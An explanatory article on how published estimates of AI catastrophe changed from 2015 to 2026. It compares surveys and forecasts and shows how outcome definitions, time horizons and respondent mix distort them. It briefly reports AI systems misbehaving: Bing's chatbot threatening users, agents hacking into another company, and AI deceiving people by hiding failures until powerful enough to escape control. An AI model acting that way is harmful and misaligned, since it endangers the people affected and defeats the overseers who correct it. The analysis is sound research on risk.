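# How published estimates of AI catastrophe changed between 2015 and 2026

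## What the estimates are and what happened in AI between 2015 and 2026

Since about 2015, AI researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies have published probabilities that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent disaster. These catastrophe estimates are informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Some careful forecasters put the chance below 1%, while the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

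Similar numbers can describe different risks. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a one in ten chance that "unaligned" AI, meaning roughly AI whose goals conflict with human ones, would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger's claim is much stronger because it covers a tenth of the time and only the death of all humans, while Ord also counted disasters that leave survivors. The two figures don't show whether anyone became more worried between 2020 and 2026, because they come from different people.

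### Degrees of belief about an event without precedent

An estimate of AI catastrophe is a person's degree of belief, or how strongly they expect something that has never happened. An insurer who gives a driver a 4% chance of an accident next year can count the accidents of thousands of similar drivers, but nobody can do that for human extinction.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* says a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic by citing past frequencies in a reference class, as an insurer does, or by calculating from a trusted model. Asteroid researchers do both. They have seen thousands of small impacts and know how impact frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has witnessed. The essay argues that AI has no comparable data or theory, which leaves personal judgment. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate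 whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, similarly told CNN that people who state such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling" (quoted by Axios).

Forecasters normally earn trust when their past predictions match events, but nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction. Scoring also works badly for rare events in general, as the essay shows with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never states a number below 1%, so G overstates the probability of every rarer event. The logarithmic scoring rule rewards forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Under this rule, if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% likely to outscore G. A forecaster could therefore turn one in a million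 into one in a hundred and still keep an excellent record for life.

The economist Tim Harford describes a partial way around the problem in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his studies of forecasting accuracy, is part of a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can observe small disasters, which may provide evidence about large ones. The AI systems put the probability of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. How far success in forecasting small disasters would carry over to large ones is again a matter of judgment.

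AI Impacts, which runs the best-known survey of AI researchers on this subject, acknowledges in its *FAQ* that the answers are probably not reliable forecasts. It collects them anyway for two reasons. The survey showed that some AI researchers worry about extinction, when many people had assumed that none did. Governments also already rely on guesses about AI when they decide whether to regulate it.

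This dispute matters more for policy than for history. Even a badly founded estimate records what someone believed on a given date, and if that person moves from 5% to 20%, something changed their mind. The record cannot show whether the new estimate is closer to the truth.

### What the terms mean

Extinction is the simplest outcome to define. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, described it to Scripps News as "literally everyone on the planet dying" (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

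Ord defines an existential catastrophe more broadly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists the forms it can take: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control of their future for good. In the chapter of *The Precipice* reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord argues that this could easily amount to an existential catastrophe, because humanity's future would then depend on how a few people had set up the system that took over, though he allows that the result might, with luck, be decent.

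Some people use "catastrophic" for less final outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts in which the term covered, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts thought that if the world carried on as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. These percentages are similar in size to Hubinger's, but they refer to very different outcomes.

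Ord's own estimate is also imprecise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds it unclear whether his "unaligned AI" category includes well-meaning systems that make mistakes, or obedient systems controlled by a tyrant. Ord himself warned that each number in his table could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI gives a range of about 3% to 30%.

The horizon of an estimate is the period it covers, such as ten years, a century, or the time until 2100. A conditional estimate assumes that something happens, usually that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, half gave at least a 5% chance that the long-run impact of such AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Their answers were conditional on such AI being built.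 A respondent who answered 5%, thought there was a 50% chance of it ever being built, and saw no danger without it would have an overall estimate of 2.5%.

Surveys usually summarize answers with a median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order, or a mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 21.6%. If the 90% answer fell to 50%, the mean would drop to 13.6% and the median would stay at 5%. Answers about AI are similarly lopsided. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a survey of AI researchers in December 2024 found 1% at the 25th percentile, 10% at the median and 25% at the 75th, with some answers as high as 100%.

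### Four kinds of record

Most of the numbers that reach the public are statements by individuals, each giving one person's belief at one date. They can show a revision, meaning a change in one person's estimate of the same outcome, only if that person later answers the same question again, and few do so carefully. Ord came fairly close in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. He called the news on AI since his book mixed and said of his risk figures that "none of them have moved that far". But he had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten, so a move from 8% to 20% might not show. In lists of many people's statements, the assumptions, time horizons and meaning of "doom" also vary from one entry to the next, as Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* acknowledges.

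A one-off survey shows what a group thinks at one time, including how much its members disagree. It says little about change, because any comparison with an earlier survey mixes up changed minds with different people and different wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is an example. It asked the audience of an event at Harvard for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The question was adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% and whose mean was 16.2%. Before the event began, the Harvard audience's median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%. The study offers several reasons for the gap: the audience had chosen to attend, the two populations differed, the new question contained an extra qualification, respondents picked from bands where the researchers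 had typed in a number, and more than two years of AI progress had passed. Only the last reason concerns anything like a change of mind, and the data cannot separate it from the rest. The design can measure how people's answers differed before and after the event.

AI Impacts put nearly identical questions to machine-learning authors in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, which makes its series of surveys the longest of its kind. Because the wording stayed nearly the same, a shift in the median between surveys cannot come from a rewritten question. It can still come from a composition effect, meaning that different people answered. AI Impacts contacted authors from two publication venues until 2022 and from six in 2023, when the number of respondents rose from 738 to the 2,778 reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts says that answers on existential risk stayed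 similar after the expansion, which suggests that the added venues had little effect on the comparison between 2022 and 2023. The series tracks the profession as a whole, so it cannot show which individuals changed their estimates.

Forecasting panels come nearest to that. They ask experts, or superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts), precisely worded questions with dates attached, and the organisers can go back to the same people later. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The organisers paid participants for successful persuasion but reported that few changed their minds. This is evidence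 of how firmly people hold their estimates, which the other kinds of record seldom provide.

Panel results can also be misread. The institute's later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) sometimes asks members what share of the panel will eventually agree with a description of the world. In one result, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute changed its report to make clear that this was a forecast of other people's opinions after a critic objected, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

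### The AI events behind the numbers

People who revise an estimate usually point to something that happened in AI. These are the events they mention most.

- 2016, AlphaGo: a program from the AI company DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Ord describes the game-playing systems of those years as pushing towards victory however the opponent tried to stop them, which made them a natural picture of the older fear, a machine that schemes its way to power.
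- 2020, GPT-3: this language model from the company OpenAI learned by predicting text and then handled many tasks for which it had no special training. It suggested that sheer scale could produce general abilities, and it drew attention towards systems that, in Ord's view, do not directly fit the older fear because they are not inherently agents.
- November 2022, ChatGPT: OpenAI's chatbot let anyone try a capable language model, and public awareness of AI and worry about it rose quickly.
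- March 2023, GPT-4: a clearly stronger model followed within months, at about the time when Microsoft's Bing chatbot was threatening some of its users. By May, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, were warning of existential risk in public.
- From late 2024, reasoning models: developers began to reward language models for reaching correct answers through long chains of intermediate steps. Ord had suggested that models learning from human text might level off near the human range without some new approach, and this was a new approach.
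- 2025 and 2026, autonomous agents: companies gave models tools and let them carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the summer of 2026 some 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, an episode that the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) connects to what pessimists had feared for years.

Agents also matter because they can do AI research, and a system that improves its own successor might speed up progress beyond what people can follow. Hubinger's warning rests largely on this possibility. According to MyJoyOnline, he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he worried about AI that can improve itself. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about whether and when such a runaway process could occur.

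### Three explanations for the movement

The simplest explanation for higher estimates is new evidence. AI systems did things sooner than people had expected, or behaved in ways that worried them, and people raised their estimates. If so, the same person should give a different answer to the same question after seeing the evidence, and should be able to say why. Evidence can also lower an estimate, for example if a model follows instructions well.

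Public attention could produce similar headlines even if people had changed their minds far less. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 110 million views. Hubinger gave his number in a reply to that post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had already given figures of similar size. Insiders had discussed such numbers for years, but many readers were seeing one for the first time. Attention may also change the estimates themselves, since people who have never worked out a probability tend to start from one they have heard.

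Estimates also depend on who is asked. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert's estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's. A newspaper that quoted superforecasters one year and AI researchers the next could report an eightfold rise even if nobody had changed their estimate. Safety researchers as a group may give higher estimates still, since worry about AI is often what brought them into the field. The essay against using these numbers in policy also suggests that a high p(doom) may have become a way to show membership in that field.

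The explanations are compatible and could all apply to September 2026. Axios described a year of large gains in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and capacity to speed up AI research. The resignation post reached a very large audience, and the widely repeated estimate came from a professional alignment researcher.

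## How to compare estimates made in different years

Readers can attribute a change in an estimate to new evidence, public attention or a different set of respondents only after checking that the earlier and later estimates are for the same question. The two can differ in the outcome, the time horizon, the condition assumed, the people who answered, and the statistic used to summarize their answers.

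Most published estimates leave out at least one of these five items. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists a mean estimate of 14.4% among AI researchers for the next 100 years alongside individual estimates ranging from 46% to 99.9%. It also notes that many experts give no time frame. A careful comparison therefore starts by writing down all five items for both estimates. If a speaker gave no date, that item has to stay blank, because a date added by the reader is not part of what the speaker said.

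The estimates by Ord (10% over a hundred years) and Hubinger (more than 10% over ten) show how the steps work.

### Match the outcomes

No formula converts the probability of a million deaths into the probability of extinction, so estimates of different outcomes may not be comparable. They can be partly compared when one outcome includes the other. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so anyone who gives extinction more than 10% must give existential catastrophe more than 10%. Hubinger's figure for extinction is therefore a minimum for his probability of existential catastrophe, which is what Ord estimated. Ord's figure doesn't set a minimum for extinction, because it also covers other kinds of existential catastrophe.

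The Delphi study of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows how much the definition matters. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers between rounds after seeing the group's answers and reasons. This one ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with specialists from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three. For each risk within their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

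The top level covered a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or harms that are hard to count, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. It could therefore include both extinction and a year of very costly fraud. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and cyberattack, 21% from people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% from false information. The last figure makes most sense if "catastrophe" includes harms much smaller than extinction. False information could plausibly do $100 billion of damage in five years, but hardly anyone thinks it has a one in eight chance of ending humanity by 2030.

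The researchers compared their results with forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range. The difference in definitions cannot explain the whole gap. The Delphi panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had put themselves forward, and the researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

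Forecasts of nuclear war show a similar effect among superforecasters alone. In 2022, one group estimated a 0.01% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050. A different group later estimated a 1% chance that one would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, a threshold about eighty times lower.

It would also be a mistake to combine the Delphi percentages as if the risks were independent. Under that assumption, 18 risks that each have a 10% chance of catastrophe would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18). The researchers warn against this calculation. They never asked for the joint probability, and the risks are probably correlated. Some also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs in both the dangerous capabilities and weapons categories.

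Even when the outcome is the same, the form of the question can greatly change the answer. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction from any cause was by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median of 1 in 30 million. A change in format between two surveys of the public could therefore affect the estimates far more than any real change of opinion.

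### Put both estimates on the same horizon

The usual tool for comparing horizons is a yearly hazard, which is roughly the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If the hazard h stays the same throughout, a probability p over T years implies

h = −ln(1 − p) / T

and the probability over some other number of years t is

p′ = 1 − e^(−ht) = 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T).

*Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic* explains how health economists use the same relation to convert rates of cancer relapse into probabilities.

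Ord's 10% over 100 years is equivalent to about 0.1% a year, and Hubinger's 10% over 10 years to about 1% a year. At Ord's annual rate, the risk over a decade is about 1%. Even the top of his stated range, 30% over the century, is equivalent to only 3.5% per decade. If Hubinger's annual rate continued for a hundred years, the total risk would be 65%.

That 65% should not be read as Hubinger's estimate for the century, because the formula behind it makes three assumptions that are all doubtful for AI. *Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries*, a review that converts probabilities of tooth decay between time frames, lists them: the hazard is constant, events are independent, and the past does not affect the future.

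The risk depends on what AI systems can do, which changes from year to year. Many people who give an estimate expect almost no risk until AI reaches some level of ability, a dangerous period around that point, and much less risk afterwards if things go well. For them, the probability by 2100 may be barely higher than by 2050. A constant yearly risk would also make catastrophe certain eventually, which few people who estimate 10% would accept.

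Uncertainty about the hazard causes a further problem. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 2% risk every year and that it carries none. Their estimate for the first year is 1%. A 2% annual risk compounds to 87% over a century, so their estimate for the century is half that, or about 43%. Extending the first-year estimate of 1% over a century gives 63%. The constant-hazard formula gives too high a figure because it ignores that each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that AI carries no risk.

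The 2022 tournament allows a direct test, because the same groups forecast AI extinction by three dates.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, median | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

If the annual risk were constant, the experts' 3% by 2100 would imply 1.1% by 2050, which matches their answer, and 0.3% by 2030, which is about fifteen times their answer. For superforecasters, the same assumption gives nearly five times their answer for 2050 and nearly 400 times their answer for 2030.

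When someone gives probabilities for several dates, a separate hazard for each interval works better. *Cost-effectiveness of short implants (6–8.5 mm) compared to regular length implants* does this for dental implants. It converts the share of implants that had failed by each check-up into a cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − p), and subtracts each value from the next. Applied to the AI experts, this method gives about 0.0025% a year until 2030, 0.05% a year from 2030 to 2050 and 0.04% a year after that. These figures describe the group rather than any one expert, because the median answer for each date can come from a different person. In the implant study, combining different trials could produce a negative hazard, which is impossible for a real implant. A negative hazard between two published AI estimates would likewise be a sign that they should not be combined.

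The conversion is still useful because it gives the average yearly risk implied by an estimate, which is higher for 10% in a decade than for 10% in a century. It also shows that the ratio between two groups' estimates can depend on the end date, so any such ratio should be given with its date. In the tournament, the median AI expert's estimate was 200 times the median superforecaster's for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

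Some estimates can be compared without assuming a hazard rate. The probability that something happens by 2036 cannot exceed the probability that it happens by 2126. So if a person once gave an outcome a 5% chance over the next century and now gives it a 10% chance over the next decade, their estimate has risen, however the risk is spread over time.

### Remove or add the condition

To compare a conditional estimate with an unconditional one, multiply:

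P(catastrophe by the date) = P(AGI by the date) × P(catastrophe by the date, given AGI by then).

The formula leaves out AI catastrophes that happen without AGI, and anyone who takes those seriously has to add a term for them.

People who say "20% if we build AGI" usually set no deadline for the disaster. If the same person gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2100, multiplying the two gives 12%. But if AGI arrived in 2095, much of the danger might fall after 2100, so 12% would be too high for the chance of disaster by 2100. Both numbers must also come from the same person, because multiplying one researcher's 20% by another's probability of AGI produces an estimate that neither of them believes.

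An unconditional estimate can rise because AGI seems nearer, even if AGI itself seems no more dangerous, so a rise alone does not show whether the likelihood of AGI or its danger was revised. Conditional and unconditional estimates differ most for people who doubt that AGI will come soon, and are almost the same for someone who is nearly certain of AGI by 2100.

"AGI" also has to mean the same thing in both statements. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that earlier surveys found that answers changed with the definition. In a February 2026 survey of people who work on existential risk, the definition required AI to be able to do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, which includes physical jobs such as construction and hairdressing. One respondent said their dates would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer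 jobs.

### Ask who answered

A survey's average can change without anyone changing their opinion if the mix of respondents changes. This is called a composition effect. Suppose 90% of respondents work on ordinary machine learning and all put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, while the other 10% work on AI safety and all put it at 30%. The mean is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. A few years later, the organisers recruit more safety researchers and the split becomes 60% to 40%. If each group gives the same answer as before, the mean doubles to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%.

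If the machine-learning researchers had also moved, from 5% to 8%, the second mean would be 16.8%, a rise of 9.3 points. The part due to changed minds is each group's change weighted by its original share: 0.9 × 3 points = 2.7 points. The remaining 6.6 points come from the changed mix of respondents. Weighting by the new shares instead gives a split of 1.8 and 7.5 points. Both splits are legitimate, and a careful analyst would report them as a range. Either way, most of the rise comes from recruitment.

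This calculation needs each group's share and average in both years. Without them, the only good protection is to ask the same individuals twice.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about AI safety makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn about it. Either way, a survey that includes people who aren't safety specialists will tend to report lower estimates than one limited to specialists.

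The survey of February 2026 shows how large the effect might be. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in work on existential risk. Before the event, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 attendees who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

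The lowest answer in the Summit sample was 5%. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave 3% for extinction from AI by the same date, so everyone in the Summit sample was above the earlier median. Much of the increase from 3% to 25% in under four years could come from the difference in who was asked, so it doesn't show that expert concern rose eightfold.

The question also differed in covering every cause, AI or otherwise. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the wider effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. It included disempowerment too, which respondents understood in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they did not think was necessarily bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment as long as human preferences still had a major influence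 on it, even if no humans of today's kind existed.

The organisers said that the sample probably leaned towards people who already believed these risks deserve dedicated work, and that publishing only the answers of those who consented added further bias. Commenters on the published results were more critical. One argued that the invitations favoured a cluster of opinion that represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He said the organisers invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, gave them essays by prominent members of the same cluster, polled them, and presented the result as the view of the field's leaders.

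He was mainly criticising the survey's questions about where money and effort should go, a subject the essays had discussed directly. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. That reply weakens the charge of coaching but not the charge of selection, which the organiser largely accepted for an event about existential risk.

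Another commenter named groups he thought the event might have missed, including academic machine learning, the campaign group PauseAI, and the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He doubted that an average across such a large gathering could represent the field's leading thinkers, and suggested asking whether the sharpest critics of the consensus had been invited. An attendee thought about half of the groups he listed had decent representation. A third commenter applied the same reasoning to AGI dates, arguing that people who expect AGI to be far off are less likely to make a career in AI safety, so a gathering of safety leaders will also lean towards early dates.

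The 25% describes a group that had already come together because of worry about existential risk. This doesn't affect whether the attendees are right, and they have probably thought about the subject more than most people. A second Summit survey that asked many of the same people the same question could measure change within the group.

### Compare like with like in the averages

Choosing the median or the mean can change a result as much as several years of events. The Summit survey's median is five times that of the 2023 survey of AI researchers (median 5%, mean 16.2%), but its mean is only twice as high. Comparing the Summit's mean with the researchers' median would give a factor of seven.

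A few very large answers have little effect on a median, but medians can mislead because people tend to give round numbers. Suppose that, of 100 respondents, 40 say 1%, 25 say 5% and 35 say 10%. The median is 5%. If 14 of the people at 1% move to 10%, the median is still 5%, although about one respondent in seven now gives an estimate ten times higher. If two more do the same, the median jumps to 10%. A median may therefore stay at 5% for years while many people change their estimates, then double because a few more do. The full distribution shows how many people gave each answer, so both kinds of change are visible.

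Forecasters sometimes use a third average, the geometric mean of the odds. It averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability, which reduces the pull of extreme answers. In the earlier example, where five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%, it gives about 9%, between the median and the mean. It can't be calculated if anyone answers exactly 0%, as several participants in the 2022 tournament did, because zero has no logarithm.

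Individual estimates can also be too imprecise to show whether a person's view has changed. Simon Fraser University plots a range wherever a person gave one, which is better than reducing Hinton's 10% to 20% to a single 15%. If Hinton later said 18%, nobody could tell whether he had raised or lowered his estimate. "More than 10%" is only a lower limit. Ord gave a threefold margin of error, so a later estimate of 15% from him would be little evidence of a change.

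### Which comparisons hold up

These comparisons are sound:

- One person answers the same question twice, and the change is larger than their rounding.
- The same panel answers twice, and the organisers match each person's two answers.
- One person's later estimate covers a shorter period or a narrower outcome than their earlier one, and is still higher.

These are weak, and need their caveats stated beside them:

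- A survey repeats its wording with new respondents from the same profession. The medians are comparable if the mix of respondents stayed similar.
- One person's two estimates cover different periods, and a constant hazard links them. Small differences mean nothing.
- One of a person's estimates is conditional on AGI, and the other is not. The comparison depends on having that person's own probability of AGI.
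- Two groups answer nearly the same question in different years, like the AI researchers of 2023 and the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

These are invalid:

- Setting the Delphi study's chances of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses against anyone's estimate of extinction.
- Presenting the step from 3% among AI experts in 2022 to 25% at the 2026 Summit as a trend.
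- Comparing one year's mean with another year's median.
- Reading a share of people as a probability. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a release on a national security survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached the limit they would set for continuing to pursue US leadership in AI. Someone with a limit of 1% and an estimate of 1% belongs to that 61%.

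## Estimates published from 2015 to 2020

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet people who worried about the long-term dangers of AI. The open letter linked with the meeting called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial but gave no probability of catastrophe, and no such figure from the conference appears in the public record. Attendees who wanted an estimate had to rely on a survey that two philosophers at Oxford University had finished about eighteen months earlier.

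### The survey that already existed

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and published the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and then divide 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

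| Group | Answered | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Attendees of two Oxford conferences on AGI, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom's abstract reported a chance of about one in three that the outcome would be "bad" or "extremely bad". That figure combines 13% for "on balance bad" with 18% for existential catastrophe, so quoting it as a catastrophe estimate nearly doubles the 18%. The 18% is conditional on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) being developed and has no end date.

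The overall mean depends heavily on the proportion of respondents from each group. Conference attendees made up 115 of the 170 respondents, and their combined mean was about 22%. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors had a combined mean of about 7%. With other proportions, the overall mean could have been anywhere between those two figures.

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so those attendees knew who was asking. Their invitation to the most cited authors said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to answer because he thought the questionnaire was biased. To find out whether people like him were missing from the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more answers. They compared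 the dates these three gave for HLMI with everyone else's and found no sign that non-respondents expected it later. Three people are too few to settle that, and the comparison did not cover the question about catastrophe.

Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to obtain well-founded predictions, and they hoped that someone would repeat the exact questionnaire later. They also cited a poll from the early 1970s, in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual takeover of human affairs by machines. About half of those who answered the question called it "negligible" and most of the others called it "substantial". Michie collected words rather than probabilities, so his results cannot be put on the same scale as those of later polls.

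### A range from 0% to 10%

The first new estimate came in February 2015, a month after the Puerto Rico meeting, when the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. In it, Dennis Pamlin of the foundation and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute tried to assign probabilities to dangers ranging from asteroids to AI. For most risks they estimated the probability of two outcomes over the next 100 years. An "infinite impact" meant that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. An "infinite threshold" was a disaster large enough to set off a chain of events that might end that way.

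For most dangers, the estimated chance of reaching the threshold was far higher than the chance of an infinite impact. Synthetic biology, for example, had a 1% chance of reaching the threshold and a 0.01% chance of an infinite impact. For AI, both estimates were 0% to 10%. Global Challenges explained that most experts expected any AI powerful enough to reach the threshold to slip out of control very quickly and cause an infinite impact as well. This view implies that few AI disasters would be survivable, which several of the researchers below rejected.

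The 2015 range of 0–10% was consistent with both the view that there was no danger and the view that the chance was one in ten, so later estimates at or below 10% don't show whether opinion had changed. Pamlin and Armstrong called all their numbers "placeholder estimates" and planned to improve them with methods such as expert elicitation and simulation.

According to Global Challenges, the only existing estimates of the danger from AI had come from a small group, many of whom had "a passion for AI". This was the danger the foundation understood least, and the endnote for its estimate lists two sources. One is a 2008 survey, which Bostrom wrote up with his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg, and the other is a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel, together with its comments. The endnote omits the later Müller and Bostrom survey from the same institute, even though Müller contributed to the project.

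### Why some researchers expected AI to be safe by default

Apart from the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, few new estimates appeared for several years. In August 2019, AI Impacts interviewed researchers about why advanced AI might turn out well without special effort. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) describes the interviews as part of the organization's "AI optimism project".

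The clearest estimate came from Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He gave a 90% chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", meaning by pursuing its own goals against human resistance. The summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) calls this figure "extremely rough". It has no end date and assumes no extra effort from longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future and who supplied much of the early support for AI safety work. It is Shah's own view before adjusting for other researchers' views.

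Those qualifications appeared only after the interview. The interviewer had asked how likely it was that "by default things go well", without additional safety research. Shah answered "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe" and immediately added that 90% felt far too confident. The post *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) then described his answer as a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention. Things going well, no extinction through hostile AI, and safe AI systems are three different outcomes. If people gradually handed the economy to AI and lost control of their future, things would not have gone well, but there might be no extinction through hostile AI. Shah raised that possibility himself and said it still seemed "totally possible", but a note in the transcript makes clear that he was considering only AI that pursues goals other than ours. His 10% risk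 estimate therefore leaves out much of what other people count as existential catastrophe.

Shah's main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. In that case, AI systems would fail in small ways before they could fail fatally, and researchers would fix the causes. He expected some people to object that developers would only patch the symptom and release the system again, and replied that a large body of research on fairness had appeared once people noticed that AI systems treated groups unequally. He also thought companies had a strong incentive to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

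The harder objection was that an AI system might hide its failures until it was powerful enough for them to matter. Shah agreed that almost any path to extinction would involve deception, since people would otherwise switch the system off. But he found it strange to suppose that no weaker system would be caught trying to deceive people. He also expected systems to become easier to understand as they became more capable, because they would come to use human concepts such as objects, causes and intentions. He admitted that this was mostly intuition.

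Shah's overall estimate of 10% depended heavily on AI progressing gradually. He put the chance of doom at 70% or more if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. If such a jump has probability q, it contributes at least 0.7 × q to the total risk, so for his overall estimate to hold, q can be at most about 14%, even if a gradual path carries no risk. Someone who shared Shah's other views but gave a sudden jump a 50% chance would have estimated the total risk at 35% or more. Shah trusted the 70% figure least of his numbers because he found that scenario hard to picture.

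Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, was also fairly hopeful. The first reason listed in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* is that, before looking at the details, people should assign a low probability to any single problem reducing the expected value of the future by 10%. Many past problems seemed fatal to somebody, but few were. Christiano also expected several "saving throws", or later chances to recover after something goes wrong. According to Bergal, he thought there was no good evidence yet for confident pessimism. AI researchers who were calm in 2019 might therefore become worried once human-level AI was closer and the evidence was better.

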